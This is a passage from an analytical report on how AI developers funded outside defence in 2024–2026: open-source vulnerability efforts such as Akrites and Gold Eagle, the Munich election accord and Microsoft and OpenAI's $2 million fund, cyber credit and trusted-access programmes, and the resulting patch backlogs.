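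Some evidence supports that hope. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, was sceptical at first but later told Zemlin that some AI-generated patches were "pretty good". He had warned in the announcement of the March gift that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem, and said that overworked maintainers needed active help sorting reports.

Anthropic gave its most detailed reply in October, in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The company said that maintainers had gone from receiving mostly worthless AI reports to receiving high-quality ones. The share of vulnerabilities that models could find on the CyberGym test rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Over six months, Anthropic's models had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws in important open-source projects, but people had reviewed only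 about 6,000 of them.

That leaves about 23,000 candidates. Robinson's earlier estimate was that a maintainer may need two to eight hours to review a report. If the same range applied here, checking the rest would take between 46,000 and 184,000 hours, or about 23 to 92 people working full time for a year. Better evidence in each report could reduce this a good deal, and many candidates may turn out to be duplicates or mistakes. But the reviewing is only the first part of the job, because someone must then write, test and release a fix. In June the security company Endor Labs said that fewer than 5% of the thousands of validated flaws found in recent months had a patch. (Endor Labs sells products that help with this problem, and it did not publish its method alongside the figure.)

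Anthropic has a shortage of reviewers, so it offers OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans projects that sign up. The service sends maintainers reports that a model has written and no person has reviewed (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Maintainers get warnings sooner, but they have to do the checking that Anthropic's staff would otherwise do. Asking for consent makes this much fairer, since a project with no spare time can stay out. When it launched its wider programme of support for defenders, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the discoveries so far had not reduced cyber risk enough.

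The complaint is right about who has to do the extra work, but it is weaker as an argument against looking for the flaws, because they existed before the models found them and attackers can use similar models. The extra work also makes the net benefit of the March gift to maintainers smaller than $12.5 million. AWS said the money was meant specifically to help projects deal with vulnerabilities faster as AI finds more of them, and to that extent the donors are paying for work that their own products have created.

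### Akrites and Gold Eagle

Companies can reduce the burden of duplicate reports by working together. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, a joint effort to collect reports of flaws in critical open-source software and deliver fixes to maintainers. Its founders include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with banks, telecoms companies and security firms. According to InfoQ's *Linux Foundation Launches Akrites to Protect Critical Open Source Software*, Akrites handles individual flaws, while OpenSSF mainly develops standards and tools.

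Its security director, Perron (2026), in a reply on the same mailing list, confirmed that the process has four steps:

1. Akrites receives reports in confidence. The founders explained why in Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*: an unpatched flaw in a widely used package is in effect a weapon, and every extra party that knows about it makes a leak more likely.
2. The team checks that each flaw is real and merges duplicate reports. If five companies find the same mistake in one library, the maintainer should hear about it once.
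3. Engineers prepare a patch before Akrites sends the finding to the project. They try to involve the maintainers early, and Akrites plans to use the existing reporting channels of larger projects.
4. Akrites coordinates the public disclosure, so that the companies and projects that distribute the software can have fixes ready when the flaw becomes known.

The last step matters because attackers can study a published patch, work out what it fixes and attack anyone who has not installed it. The founders therefore said they would judge Akrites by how many systems install the patches, rather than by how many it publishes.

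Some packages have nobody to receive a patch, so Akrites will act as their "maintainer of last resort" and release a repaired version itself. Schwartz had heard that Akrites would also take over projects whose maintainers were too slow. Wheeler (2026), who works for the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied in the same discussion that the role applies only where a critical package has no active maintainer. The Linux Foundation (2026) had said the same in its launch announcement and promised that other fixes would go back to projects on their maintainers' terms.

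Poireault (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* that each Akrites member must provide between one and ten engineers and pay a fee that depends on which of three membership tiers it chooses. The five AI developers among the founders would supply between five and 50 engineers in total. This could help maintainers more than another round of audits, since the engineers are supposed to write the fixes. Akrites also receives seed funding from Alpha-Omega, but that money is already included in Alpha-Omega's total. Schwartz said he had heard that members could pay their fees in model credits. Wheeler did not address this in his reply, and Poireault mentions only fees and engineers.

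By August Akrites had received thousands of reports. Robinson, who is also its technology chief, estimated that 30% were duplicates, which could be merged to save maintainers work. But the team had only a first draft of its tools and planned to start taking automated reports in September. The August figures are therefore evidence of demand for the service, but not yet of how many flaws it has repaired.

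Chainguard, NVIDIA, a financial industry group, and IBM with Red Hat each announced an effort similar to Akrites at about the same time. Some have narrower aims, such as IBM and Red Hat's Project Lightwell, which concentrates on software that Red Hat's business customers use. If the groups do not share their findings, maintainers could again receive duplicate reports.

The US government has its own version, Gold Eagle, which the White House (2026) describes as a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. President Trump established it in an executive order of June 2, 2026, and the Treasury, the Department of War and the federal cyber agency run it with private companies. It receives reports, decides which are most urgent, coordinates checks on them and shares repair information with government and industry. According to the law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, it discloses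 flaws through VINCE, a system from Carnegie Mellon University. Akrites is building its platform on the same system, which may help the two exchange reports. Gold Eagle runs on existing federal resources and is not a gift from the developers, but any staff time or model access they volunteer would count as in-kind support.

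## What did developers give to protect elections and public information in 2024?

Frontier developers announced much less new grant money for the 2024 elections than they have given to open-source foundations. The clearest gift was a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI, about a tenth of a cent for each of the two billion people Microsoft expected to vote that year. Most of the companies' promises before the elections concerned their own products.

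### The Munich accord

By early 2024, voters had encountered deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings, images or videos made with AI. OPB's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024) described two apparent cases. In one, a recording that imitated President Biden discouraged Democrats from voting in New Hampshire's primary. In the other, a leading candidate in Slovakia seemed to claim to be rigging the vote.

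Twenty technology companies signed an accord to combat AI-generated election deepfakes on February 16, 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of political and military leaders. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). The number of signatories later rose to 27.

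Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) contains eight commitments, which ran only "through 2024". Five concern the companies' own models and platforms: developing watermarks and similar markers, assessing models for risk, detecting deceptive content, responding to it, and telling the public about these efforts. Two more cover cooperation, first with other companies and then with academics and civil society. The eighth, on public awareness, comes closest to a promise to support defence outside the companies. A company could keep it by running education campaigns, releasing free tools or supporting organisations that work on the problem.

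The accord's wording gave companies a lot of discretion. They committed to "seeking to detect" fakes and "working toward" attaching machine-readable labels to AI-made content, and they excluded models meant mainly for research or for business customers. The accord set no sum of money, and a signatory could have honoured every commitment without giving any to an outside organisation. It also didn't provide for an audit or require anyone to report on progress. When the companies signed, Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, a think tank at New York University's law school, asked in Governing's *Big Tech's New Rules of the Road for AI and Elections* whether they would report at least quarterly on what they were doing and how much they were investing.

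### The Societal Resilience Fund

Microsoft and OpenAI did give some. In May 2024, Microsoft (2024) announced the $2 million Societal Resilience Fund, which it presented as a way to keep promises that both companies had made in the accord and, earlier, at the White House. It named four recipients:

- The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which writes a technical standard for recording where images and videos come from.
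- Older Adults Technology Services (OATS), which belongs to AARP, an American organisation for older people.
- International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy and advises election authorities.
- Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies, media organisations and civil society together to agree on good practice.

Microsoft did not publish the size of each grant, but three recipients' shares have since become public. *How C2PA Helps Combat Misleading Information* (Ramaswami, 2024) puts C2PA's share at $500,000. OATS reported its share as $450,000. International IDEA's accounts show €700,000 in cash from Microsoft, or roughly $750,000 at the exchange rates of the time. The three shares total about $1.7 million, leaving about $300,000 for Partnership on AI and any recipient that Microsoft did not name.

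| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Reported output |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA | $500,000 | A campaign to explain watermarks and other ways of disclosing AI content | No report seems to have appeared |
| OATS | $450,000 | Teaching older Americans about AI | Ten classes, a guide and two videos |
| International IDEA | €700,000 | Training election officials, civil society and the media | Five workshops |
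| Partnership on AI | Not published, probably at most $300,000 | Updating its guidance on AI-made media and collecting examples of its use | Case studies from supporters of the guidance |

C2PA's standard, Content Credentials, attaches to an image or video a signed record of who made it and how they edited it. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, ties the record to the exact pixels, so anyone can check whether the record belongs to that file. The record does not establish that the picture is true, and because the system is voluntary, a person making a deepfake can leave it out. Both donors belonged to C2PA, and OpenAI joined its steering committee the month the Fund launched. A quarter of the Fund therefore went towards explaining a standard that the donors were building into their own products. The public benefits from understanding the standard, but the donors had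 an obvious commercial interest.

The donors' interest is easier to see in the OATS grant. OATS's *Empowering Older Adults through Accessible Technology* lists ten classes, of which two, "AI and Disinformation" and "Is That AI?", are plainly about spotting deception. Three others teach ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, and another is about using AI in a small business. Much of this was general training in the use of AI, so only part of the $450,000 should count as outside defence, although some familiarity with chatbots may well help people recognise AI content. OATS tested participants' knowledge at the start and end of the project, but its account of the grant omits the scores, which could have shown whether the classes worked, and the number of people taught.

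Partnership on AI's results are the hardest to credit to the Fund. Partnership on AI (2025) reported that it published 16 case studies in 2024 on how companies, broadcasters and others had applied its guidance on AI-made media. The organisations that backed the guidance had to submit a case study anyway, so many of these might have appeared without the grant. The final round, Partnership on AI's *From Deepfakes to Disclosure*, brought the total to 18.

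### When the money reached election officials

International IDEA is the only recipient whose audited accounts let readers follow the gift from announcement to use. The donors announced the Fund in May 2024, and Microsoft paid the full €700,000 that year. International IDEA counts a project grant as income only once it has substantially met the grant's conditions, so the income figure is a fair guide to how much work it had done. Its *Financial Statements 2024* (2025) show income of €230,000 from the grant that year. Its *Audited Financial Statements 2025* add €423,000, and the project's end date moved from May to October 2025. International IDEA therefore recorded nearly two-thirds of the income after the election year.

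The workshops also came late. According to International IDEA's *AI for Electoral Actors*, the first took place in Kuala Lumpur on November 18–20, 2024, two weeks after the US presidential election. The second followed in Tirana in December, and the third in Johannesburg in April 2025. The other two locations were Panama City and Dakar.

The donors had introduced the Fund by pointing to the two billion people voting in 2024, but its largest known grant paid for training that came too late for nearly all of them. Election authorities still had later votes to prepare for, so the timing doesn't show that the grant was wasted. Albania, which hosted the second workshop, held a parliamentary election the following May. In International IDEA's *AI Literacy for Electoral Actors*, the head of Australia's electoral commission described thinking about how to use AI in running elections and how to regulate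 its use by campaigners. Both questions will matter beyond 2024. No one seems to have published a measure of what participants did differently after the training.

### Services that needed no grant

The companies did more through their products. In the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update*, a set of signatories' self-reports from September 2024, OpenAI described working with the association of American state election officials to have ChatGPT direct people who asked about registration or polling places to official websites. It also attached C2PA records to images from its DALL·E 3 model. Meta labelled AI-made images on its platforms, and Google restricted its consumer AI products' answers about elections.

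These measures may have protected more voters than the Fund did, since they reached people when they asked a question or saw a picture. They do not meet the definition of outside defence because the companies were making their own products safer.

Microsoft's training for people in politics counts as in-kind support. By September it had held more than 150 sessions in 23 countries for over 4,700 participants, about 31 per session. Microsoft did not put a value on the staff time. Its advertising is harder to assess. Microsoft reported that its awareness campaigns outside the United States had reached more than 350 million people and produced almost three million "engagements", a rate below 1%. An engagement may be only a click, and neither number measures whether anyone became better at recognising a fake.

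### Did the signatories keep their promises?

Three months after the signing, CyberScoop reported that policymakers and researchers had not seen enough concrete action. In February 2025, the Brennan Center published *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI*, which compared the eight commitments with what the 27 signatories had written in reply to a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, in the September updates, and in answer to the center's own questions that December. From these accounts, it judged whether each company had met each commitment, met it in part, or reported no progress.

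About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information. Fewer than half supplied a September update, and only 12 answered the Brennan Center. Across the three occasions, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments. Six companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, responded every time. Anthropic's reply to Warner covered seven commitments but left out public education, the commitment closest to outside defence.

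These results mainly measure companies' reporting. According to the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the researchers accepted the companies' claims without checking them, and 65.5% of the lowest ratings were given because a company had sent no report. Some companies may have done useful work without reporting it, and others may have exaggerated. The Brennan Center could not check, because the accord gave outsiders no right to inspect anything and the companies had not agreed on what to measure. It recommended that signatories of any future accord pay into a common fund for independent audits.

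### Fact-checking money

The Brennan Center's example of good reporting was Google's reply to Warner, which cited a €25 million contribution. The main assessment calls this a gift to the Global Fact Check Fund, while the appendix calls it spending on media literacy and lists support for fact-checkers separately. The appendix is probably right, because Google promised €25 million to a new European Media and Information Fund in 2021. Google and YouTube announced a different sum, $13.2 million, for the Global Fact Check Fund in November 2022. The Poynter Institute's fact-checking network runs that fund. Both pledges are many times larger than the Societal Resilience Fund, but they came before the accord and so cannot count as new money resulting from it.

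Meta had paid independent fact-checkers since 2016 to rate posts on Facebook and, later, Instagram. When they rated a post as false or altered, Meta showed it to fewer people and added an explanation. This was closer to buying a service than to making a gift, because the ratings helped Meta run its own platforms. But the payments also supported newsrooms whose published work anyone could read, and those newsrooms lost income when Meta cut these payments.

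In January 2025, soon after the US election, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users, while keeping the fact-checkers in other countries for the time being. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased, which they denied. Google said in June 2025 that its search results would stop showing a special summary of fact-checkers' verdicts, and in October the British charity Full Fact said Google had stopped funding it.

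A fact-checker that depends on a platform for money is vulnerable when the platform changes its policy, even if the fact-checker has done good work. Neither company had broken the accord, whose commitments had already expired.

### How much deception was there?

AI-made deception was less common in 2024 than many people had feared. The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that it changed the result of any major election, although it argued that fake robocalls and similar tactics were already damaging public debate. In December 2024, Meta said that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had identified around that year's major elections. Meta had reason to welcome a low figure because it builds AI models and sells advertising next to such content. The figure also leaves out anything its fact-checkers didn't notice.

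Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reached a similar conclusion from different evidence. They examined 78 election deepfakes collected by WIRED magazine and judged that half were not meant to deceive anyone. Some campaigns had used AI openly, for example to translate a speech. For the deceptive cases, they thought people could have made similar content without AI at modest cost. The Munich signatories had also acknowledged that traditional "cheapfakes", such as crudely edited videos, could serve the same purposes.

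The Societal Resilience Fund should not be credited with the quiet year, because International IDEA had held no workshops before the US vote. Labels and restrictions on the companies' own products may have helped, but nobody can observe how many deepfakes would have circulated without them. The quiet year does not make the spending pointless, just as a year without a fire does not make fire insurance pointless. AI models have also improved enormously since 2024, so the risk may be higher now.

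### What remained by the 2026 midterms

No second round of the Societal Resilience Fund seems to have appeared by the US midterm elections of November 2026. The fund's closest successor was a multi-year partnership that OpenAI announced in *Partnering with AARP to help keep older adults safe online* (2025). The partnership continued the work with OATS but moved its focus from deceptive election content to scams, privacy and general use of AI. OpenAI did not state how much it would pay.

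The other recipients' work also ended or changed. International IDEA's project had ended a year before the midterms. Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) describes a new programme on AI and human connection, which grew out of the organisation's work on AI-made media. TrueMedia, a nonprofit that had worked with Microsoft to offer journalists and officials free tools for checking suspicious media, closed in January 2025 and released its technology for others to use.

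OpenAI was still using the language of resilience for its grants in August 2026, when it announced funding for 14 projects on "economic opportunity and societal resilience" in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*. Semafor put the grants' value at $1 million in funding and up to $1 million in model credits. The total of up to $2 million matches the headline size of the 2024 fund, but up to half of it is in credits, and the projects are mostly about economic and social policy. The OpenAI Foundation, whose giving needs separate treatment, had also committed far larger sums to community organisations, though not specifically to protect elections.

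An election gives donors a good reason to announce a gift, but few people ask about the gift once the election is over. Recipients need time to hire trainers, adapt the material to each region and find dates when officials are free, which is difficult in the months before a vote. Six months was too short for International IDEA. If Microsoft and OpenAI had paid the same $2 million a year earlier, or promised it in instalments through 2026, the first workshops could have come before the 2024 votes and later ones could have used what the trainers had learned.

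A review of the 2024 elections, summarised in the Electoral Integrity Project's *Electoral Integrity-IDEA report on 'Review of the 2024 Super-Cycle Year of Elections'*, called for election authorities to have adequate and sustainable funding, free from political influence. Government money does not always meet that standard. International IDEA's US government grant for work on electoral reform was due to run until December 2027 but ended in April 2025.

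## What did the credit and model-access programmes of 2026 provide?

The largest offers of 2026 were for the use of AI models, whereas the election gifts of 2024 mostly paid for training and public education. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged up to about $1.15 billion in model credits, subsidised access and related help, including $1 billion in a single OpenAI pledge. The companies do not say in their announcements how much of this defenders have used. The clearest results are from Anthropic's own search for flaws in open-source software. By November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

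### How trusted access works

A security engineer trying to confirm that a flaw is dangerous may ask a model the same question as an intruder trying to exploit it. Developers therefore put filters on their public models, but these also block some honest work. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that Anthropic deliberately made the filters on one new model, Claude Fable 5, conservative at launch, even though this meant turning away some legitimate security work.

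Trusted access relaxes the filters for people who can show who they are and what they are defending. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, which the company introduced in October.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to intrusions, analysing malicious software, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
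| Red Team Access | Simulated attacks on systems whose owners have agreed to them | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Simulated attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

The checks become stricter with each tier. An individual who applies for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number, and confirm that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. For Red Team Access, it must also carry out background checks and show evidence of its expertise, such as testers' certificates. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Every tier forbids extortion, election interference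 and the mass destruction of data.

These rules do not necessarily exclude a small water utility. Anthropic says that Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure, and anyone can use its ordinary models to review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts. But the programme requires a paid plan, so a utility that passes the checks still pays for what it uses unless it also receives credits.

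Besides its Blue models, OpenAI's Daybreak has a Red tier, which gives approved organisations specialised cyber models for more sensitive tasks.

Many defenders never use the most capable model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that direct access is the riskiest kind, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harmful work. Someone who receives only a patch or an alert has much less opportunity to do so. Anthropic's own scanning product, Claude Security, works in four steps:

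1. The customer chooses a body of its own code.
2. Claude Mythos 5 scans the code for flaws.
3. The customer receives a list of findings, each with a suggested fix and ratings of how severe the flaw is and how confident the model is.
4. A person reviews each fix and decides whether to apply it.

The customer cannot ask Mythos for anything else. Other security companies can build similar products, or their staff can run the model and send clients finished, reviewed work. The second arrangement is probably better for a town with no programmer, because it comes with people who understand the results. Neither arrangement is necessarily a gift, since Anthropic charges its normal rates for Claude Security scans and a security company can charge for its staff's time.

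Trusted access also lets developers decide which defenders get help first. According to Axios, organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, an earlier version of the model. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its rules. A hospital that comes to rely on such a model could lose access if the company stops offering it or decides the hospital has broken its rules.

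### Anthropic's credits

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the company's largest offer on April 7, which included up to $100 million in credits. Twelve launch organisations, including Anthropic, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software received access to Mythos Preview. Split equally among about 50 partners, the full $100 million would have been about $2 million each.

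In June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. The announcement mentioned no additional credits. If none were added, an equal split among all 200 organisations would give each about $500,000 in credits.

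Anthropic chose organisations whose code many others rely on. For most of these organisations, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This seems a sensible way to ration access, since one fix by a software supplier can protect every small utility that installs the update. It also meant that much of the direct help went to organisations such as Apple, Microsoft and NVIDIA, which could have paid for it.

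About 200 organisations is also very few compared with the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic said in June would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, and said those companies might release them without adequate safeguards.

The second offer, the Defender Advantage Fund, followed in August with $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. The credits are meant to support patching known flaws in widely used projects, automating scanning and patching in ways other projects can copy, and redesigning software so that whole classes of attack no longer work. Anthropic planned to start with a few large pilot grants and promised details of the first recipients "in the coming weeks". More than three months later,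 it does not seem to have named any, so the Fund should still be counted as a pledge.

In October, Anthropic launched a programme to protect the computers that control physical equipment in power grids, water systems and transport. It offers on-site engineers and threat research as well as models. Kovacs reported 11 participating firms, including the security company CrowdStrike and the industrial group Hitachi. On-site engineers address a staff shortage more directly than credits do. However, *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) quoted a warning that such control systems are "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

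### OpenAI's billion

OpenAI's programme also began with large organisations. In April, OpenAI listed Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Cisco, NVIDIA and 13 other companies as participants in Trusted Access for Cyber. It also gave a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to the American and British government institutes that test AI, so they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

By September, thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. This is the best published figure for uptake, but OpenAI gave it when it announced the $1 billion pledge, so it covers people who already had access, including staff at security companies, defence organisations and law enforcement agencies. It does not show how many water utilities or small banks have received subsidised access since.

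To use the $1 billion OpenAI pledged within six months, defenders would have to consume about $5.5 million worth of help a day. If the average recipient took $50,000 worth, OpenAI would need 20,000 recipients, ten times the number of organisations and workspaces it had approved by September. A few very large users could make up much of the difference, but the pledge was not meant for them.

There is some evidence of interest among utilities. OpenAI's second meeting for them drew participants from 40 states and the District of Columbia, who together serve more than half of the US population. To serve that many people, the group must have included many large utilities, which can more easily spare someone to attend.

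The pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) is a better test of whether smaller organisations can use the tools. The Center for Internet Security (2026), the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC, plans to include public bodies of different sizes, regions and levels of experience. These bodies will use OpenAI's models to find and check weaknesses, decide which matter most and help fix them. The nonprofit will then publish guidance and lessons for others.

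According to Cybersecurity Dive, the pilot lasts six months, so it is unsurprising that no results seem to have appeared by early December. OpenAI announced the $1 billion on the same day as the pilot and wants defenders to use it within six months too. If both keep to schedule, small organisations will learn from the pilot how to use the credits at about the time the credits run out. OpenAI could avoid this by extending the deadline for smaller recipients.

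OpenAI said that teams using its earlier offer of up to $1 million, made after the attacks on water systems, had reviewed code and system settings, written patches and confirmed that the fixes worked while the water kept running. It did not say how many utilities took part or how much of the money they used. The size of the offer is also uncertain. SamSearch's *OpenAI Provides $1M Cybersecurity Support to Michigan's Water Infrastructure* (2026) describes $1 million in credits for Michigan alone, but OpenAI's wording could mean that all the affected states and utilities shared that sum. Since the July attacks hit utilities in at least 12 states, the maximum could be $1 million or at least $12 million.

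OpenAI's half-price offer to governments covers Daybreak Blue but not Red. In *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI says the offer "builds upon" its $1 billion pledge but doesn't say whether the discounts count towards it, which also makes its total support harder to calculate. The wider agreement runs until the end of 2028, giving a town more time to plan than six months of credits would.

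OpenAI had also promised to extend its support to partner countries. On September 23, it offered Daybreak to the Ukrainian government to defend civilian infrastructure. Ukrainian teams are to use it to find flaws and to develop and test fixes more quickly. Ukraine's national response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospitals, energy and telecommunications, so the Ukrainian teams have more experience than most of the American utilities OpenAI hopes to reach.

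### Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

Google, Microsoft and Amazon received access to Anthropic's model through Glasswing, and they also provide the model to other participants through their cloud services. All three contributed to the joint cash grant that the Linux Foundation announced in March. Meta did not contribute to that grant and was not a Glasswing launch partner.

The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*, a report hosted on Microsoft's website, describes a pilot that offered a different kind of help by giving water utilities free coaches. Each coach met regularly with the employee responsible for cybersecurity and helped that person write policies and prepare for an attack. The pilot's course was meant for people with or without a background in security.

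### Biological defence

OpenAI runs a similar access scheme for biology. Its GPT-Rosalind model is for life sciences research, where the same knowledge can help stop or cause an outbreak. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes sponsored access and launch support for vetted developers building defences, and access for selected US and allied government bodies. According to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, sponsored use is free and covers work such as modelling epidemics, detecting outbreaks and developing treatments. Qualified teams in any country can apply.

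OpenAI described three organisations' work in some detail:

- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory combines AI with simulation and laboratory tests to design treatments for new biological threats.
- Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to use GPT-Rosalind to screen altered enzymes more quickly.
- The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, is working to shorten the time needed to produce a vaccine against a new epidemic.

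OpenAI gave no dollar value for this support, so it is not part of the $1.15 billion. The announcement describes plans more than results. GPT-Rosalind may suggest promising treatments much faster than laboratories can test them, and somebody else has to pay for the tests, clinical trials and manufacturing.

### Can defenders fix flaws as fast as models find them?

Anthropic publishes enough data on its open-source scans to test this. Its models find possible flaws, and outside security firms check some of them before Anthropic tells the maintainers. Anthropic also sends unchecked findings directly to maintainers who ask for them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a public mailing list, reproduces the May figures for reports and patches, which Anthropic (2026) has since updated.

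| Anthropic's open-source scans | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still waiting roughly tripled. Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic sent about 150 new reports a week and maintainers patched about 23. The comparison is approximate because Anthropic removed many duplicates from the November totals (*About this dashboard*, 2026). Some of the 4,458 flaws still waiting may also be false alarms, since 3,225 of the reports had gone to maintainers without an outside check. False alarms probably explain only a small part of the backlog, because the outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed.

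Maintainers are one bottleneck, and reporting flaws to them is another. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, of which Anthropic had reported only 1,862 to maintainers by that route. Some of the other 4,147 were already known or not worth fixing, but Anthropic says limits on capacity have stopped it from reporting many flaws it knows are real.

In its first progress report, published in May and also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most of the reported flaws were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get before details become public. Some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

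The November figures weaken the first explanation. By then, every report sent before May 22 was more than 160 days old. Even if all 629 patches had been for those 1,596 early reports, about 60% of the reports would still have had no known patch. Duplicates and unannounced fixes may explain some of these, but overload probably explains many of them.

Companies that fix their own code have moved faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, some 30 times the rate at which flaws Anthropic reported to open-source projects were patched, although the customers' flaws may have been easier to fix. Anthropic says this is because the companies were repairing their own software,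 whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. If that is right, paying more people to maintain open-source code would do more good than finding more flaws in it.

Glasswing's partners are harder to judge as a group because Anthropic published no total for how many flaws they had confirmed or fixed. By late May they had found more than 10,000 that Anthropic rated high or critical in severity. One partner, Cloudflare, found 400 of these and said that the model raised false alarms less often than human testers did.

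The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data they could not check. Anthropic has partly answered this for its open-source scans by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding in a public ledger and revealing the details later, so anyone can confirm that it has not changed them. The dashboard now names dozens of flaws in programs such as Linux, LibreOffice and Wireshark. Outsiders still have no comparable way to check the partners' 10,000 flaws.

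Patrick Garrity examined the ledger in its first weeks in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, written for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. He noticed that some patches were older than Anthropic's reports, so the maintainers may have found those flaws without its help. He also estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report all its candidates at the early pace. By November the wait had grown to more than four years for the nearly 33,000 candidates not yet reported, at the average pace since May, although checking would rule many of them out.

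In a joint report that CyberScoop described in June, three security organisations concluded that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch them. Anthropic's count does not measure how many people have installed the patches.

Small utilities buy most of their software and usually cannot rewrite it. They can install a supplier's update, change a setting or disconnect a machine, but doing any of these badly could interrupt the water supply. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* observed that many such organisations need more workers who understand how to protect physical equipment, which subsidised models and training do not supply.

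OpenAI accepts that access is useful only with training and support, and says it aims to fix flaws faster as well as find more of them. It has published the design of a system that checks flaws and prepares tested fixes for people to review. Errol Weiss, the security chief of a group that shares threat information among hospitals, told Cybersecurity Dive that subsidised access could bring essential protection to the "last mile". The work after the water attacks also suggests that models can help a utility when they come with technical support.

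There is not yet enough evidence to tell how often that happens. The MS-ISAC pilot could provide it if the Center for Internet Security reported how many weaknesses the participants found, how many they fixed by the end, and how many staff hours each fix took.

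## Does money from a developer's foundation count?

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owns about a quarter of it, is worth far more than all the programmes described so far combined, but it has published very little about grants for outside defence. OpenAI created the wealth behind the Foundation's grants but does not pay for them, so a comparison of giving with need should show them separately from the company's own giving.

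### How the Foundation gets its money

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit business in 2019. In October 2025 it turned that business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its charter, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* explains that the Foundation controls the company and that the two have the same mission.

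Until then the nonprofit was a small charity. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 shows one employee, $4,433 in donations received and $7,610,333 in grants, up from $2,641,712 in 2023. The nonprofit paid for most of the 2024 grants from savings, and its net assets fell from about $21 million to $14 million. The filing describes the grants as support for AI alignment, AI safety and "economic empowerment", so probably little of the $7.6 million went to outside defence.

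By the end of 2025 the Foundation's stake was worth $167 billion, nearly 12,000 times what the charity had at the start of the year. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting a New York Times report on the latest tax filing, divides this into $140.2 billion of equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. The Foundation now has more assets than Harvard University or the Gates Foundation.

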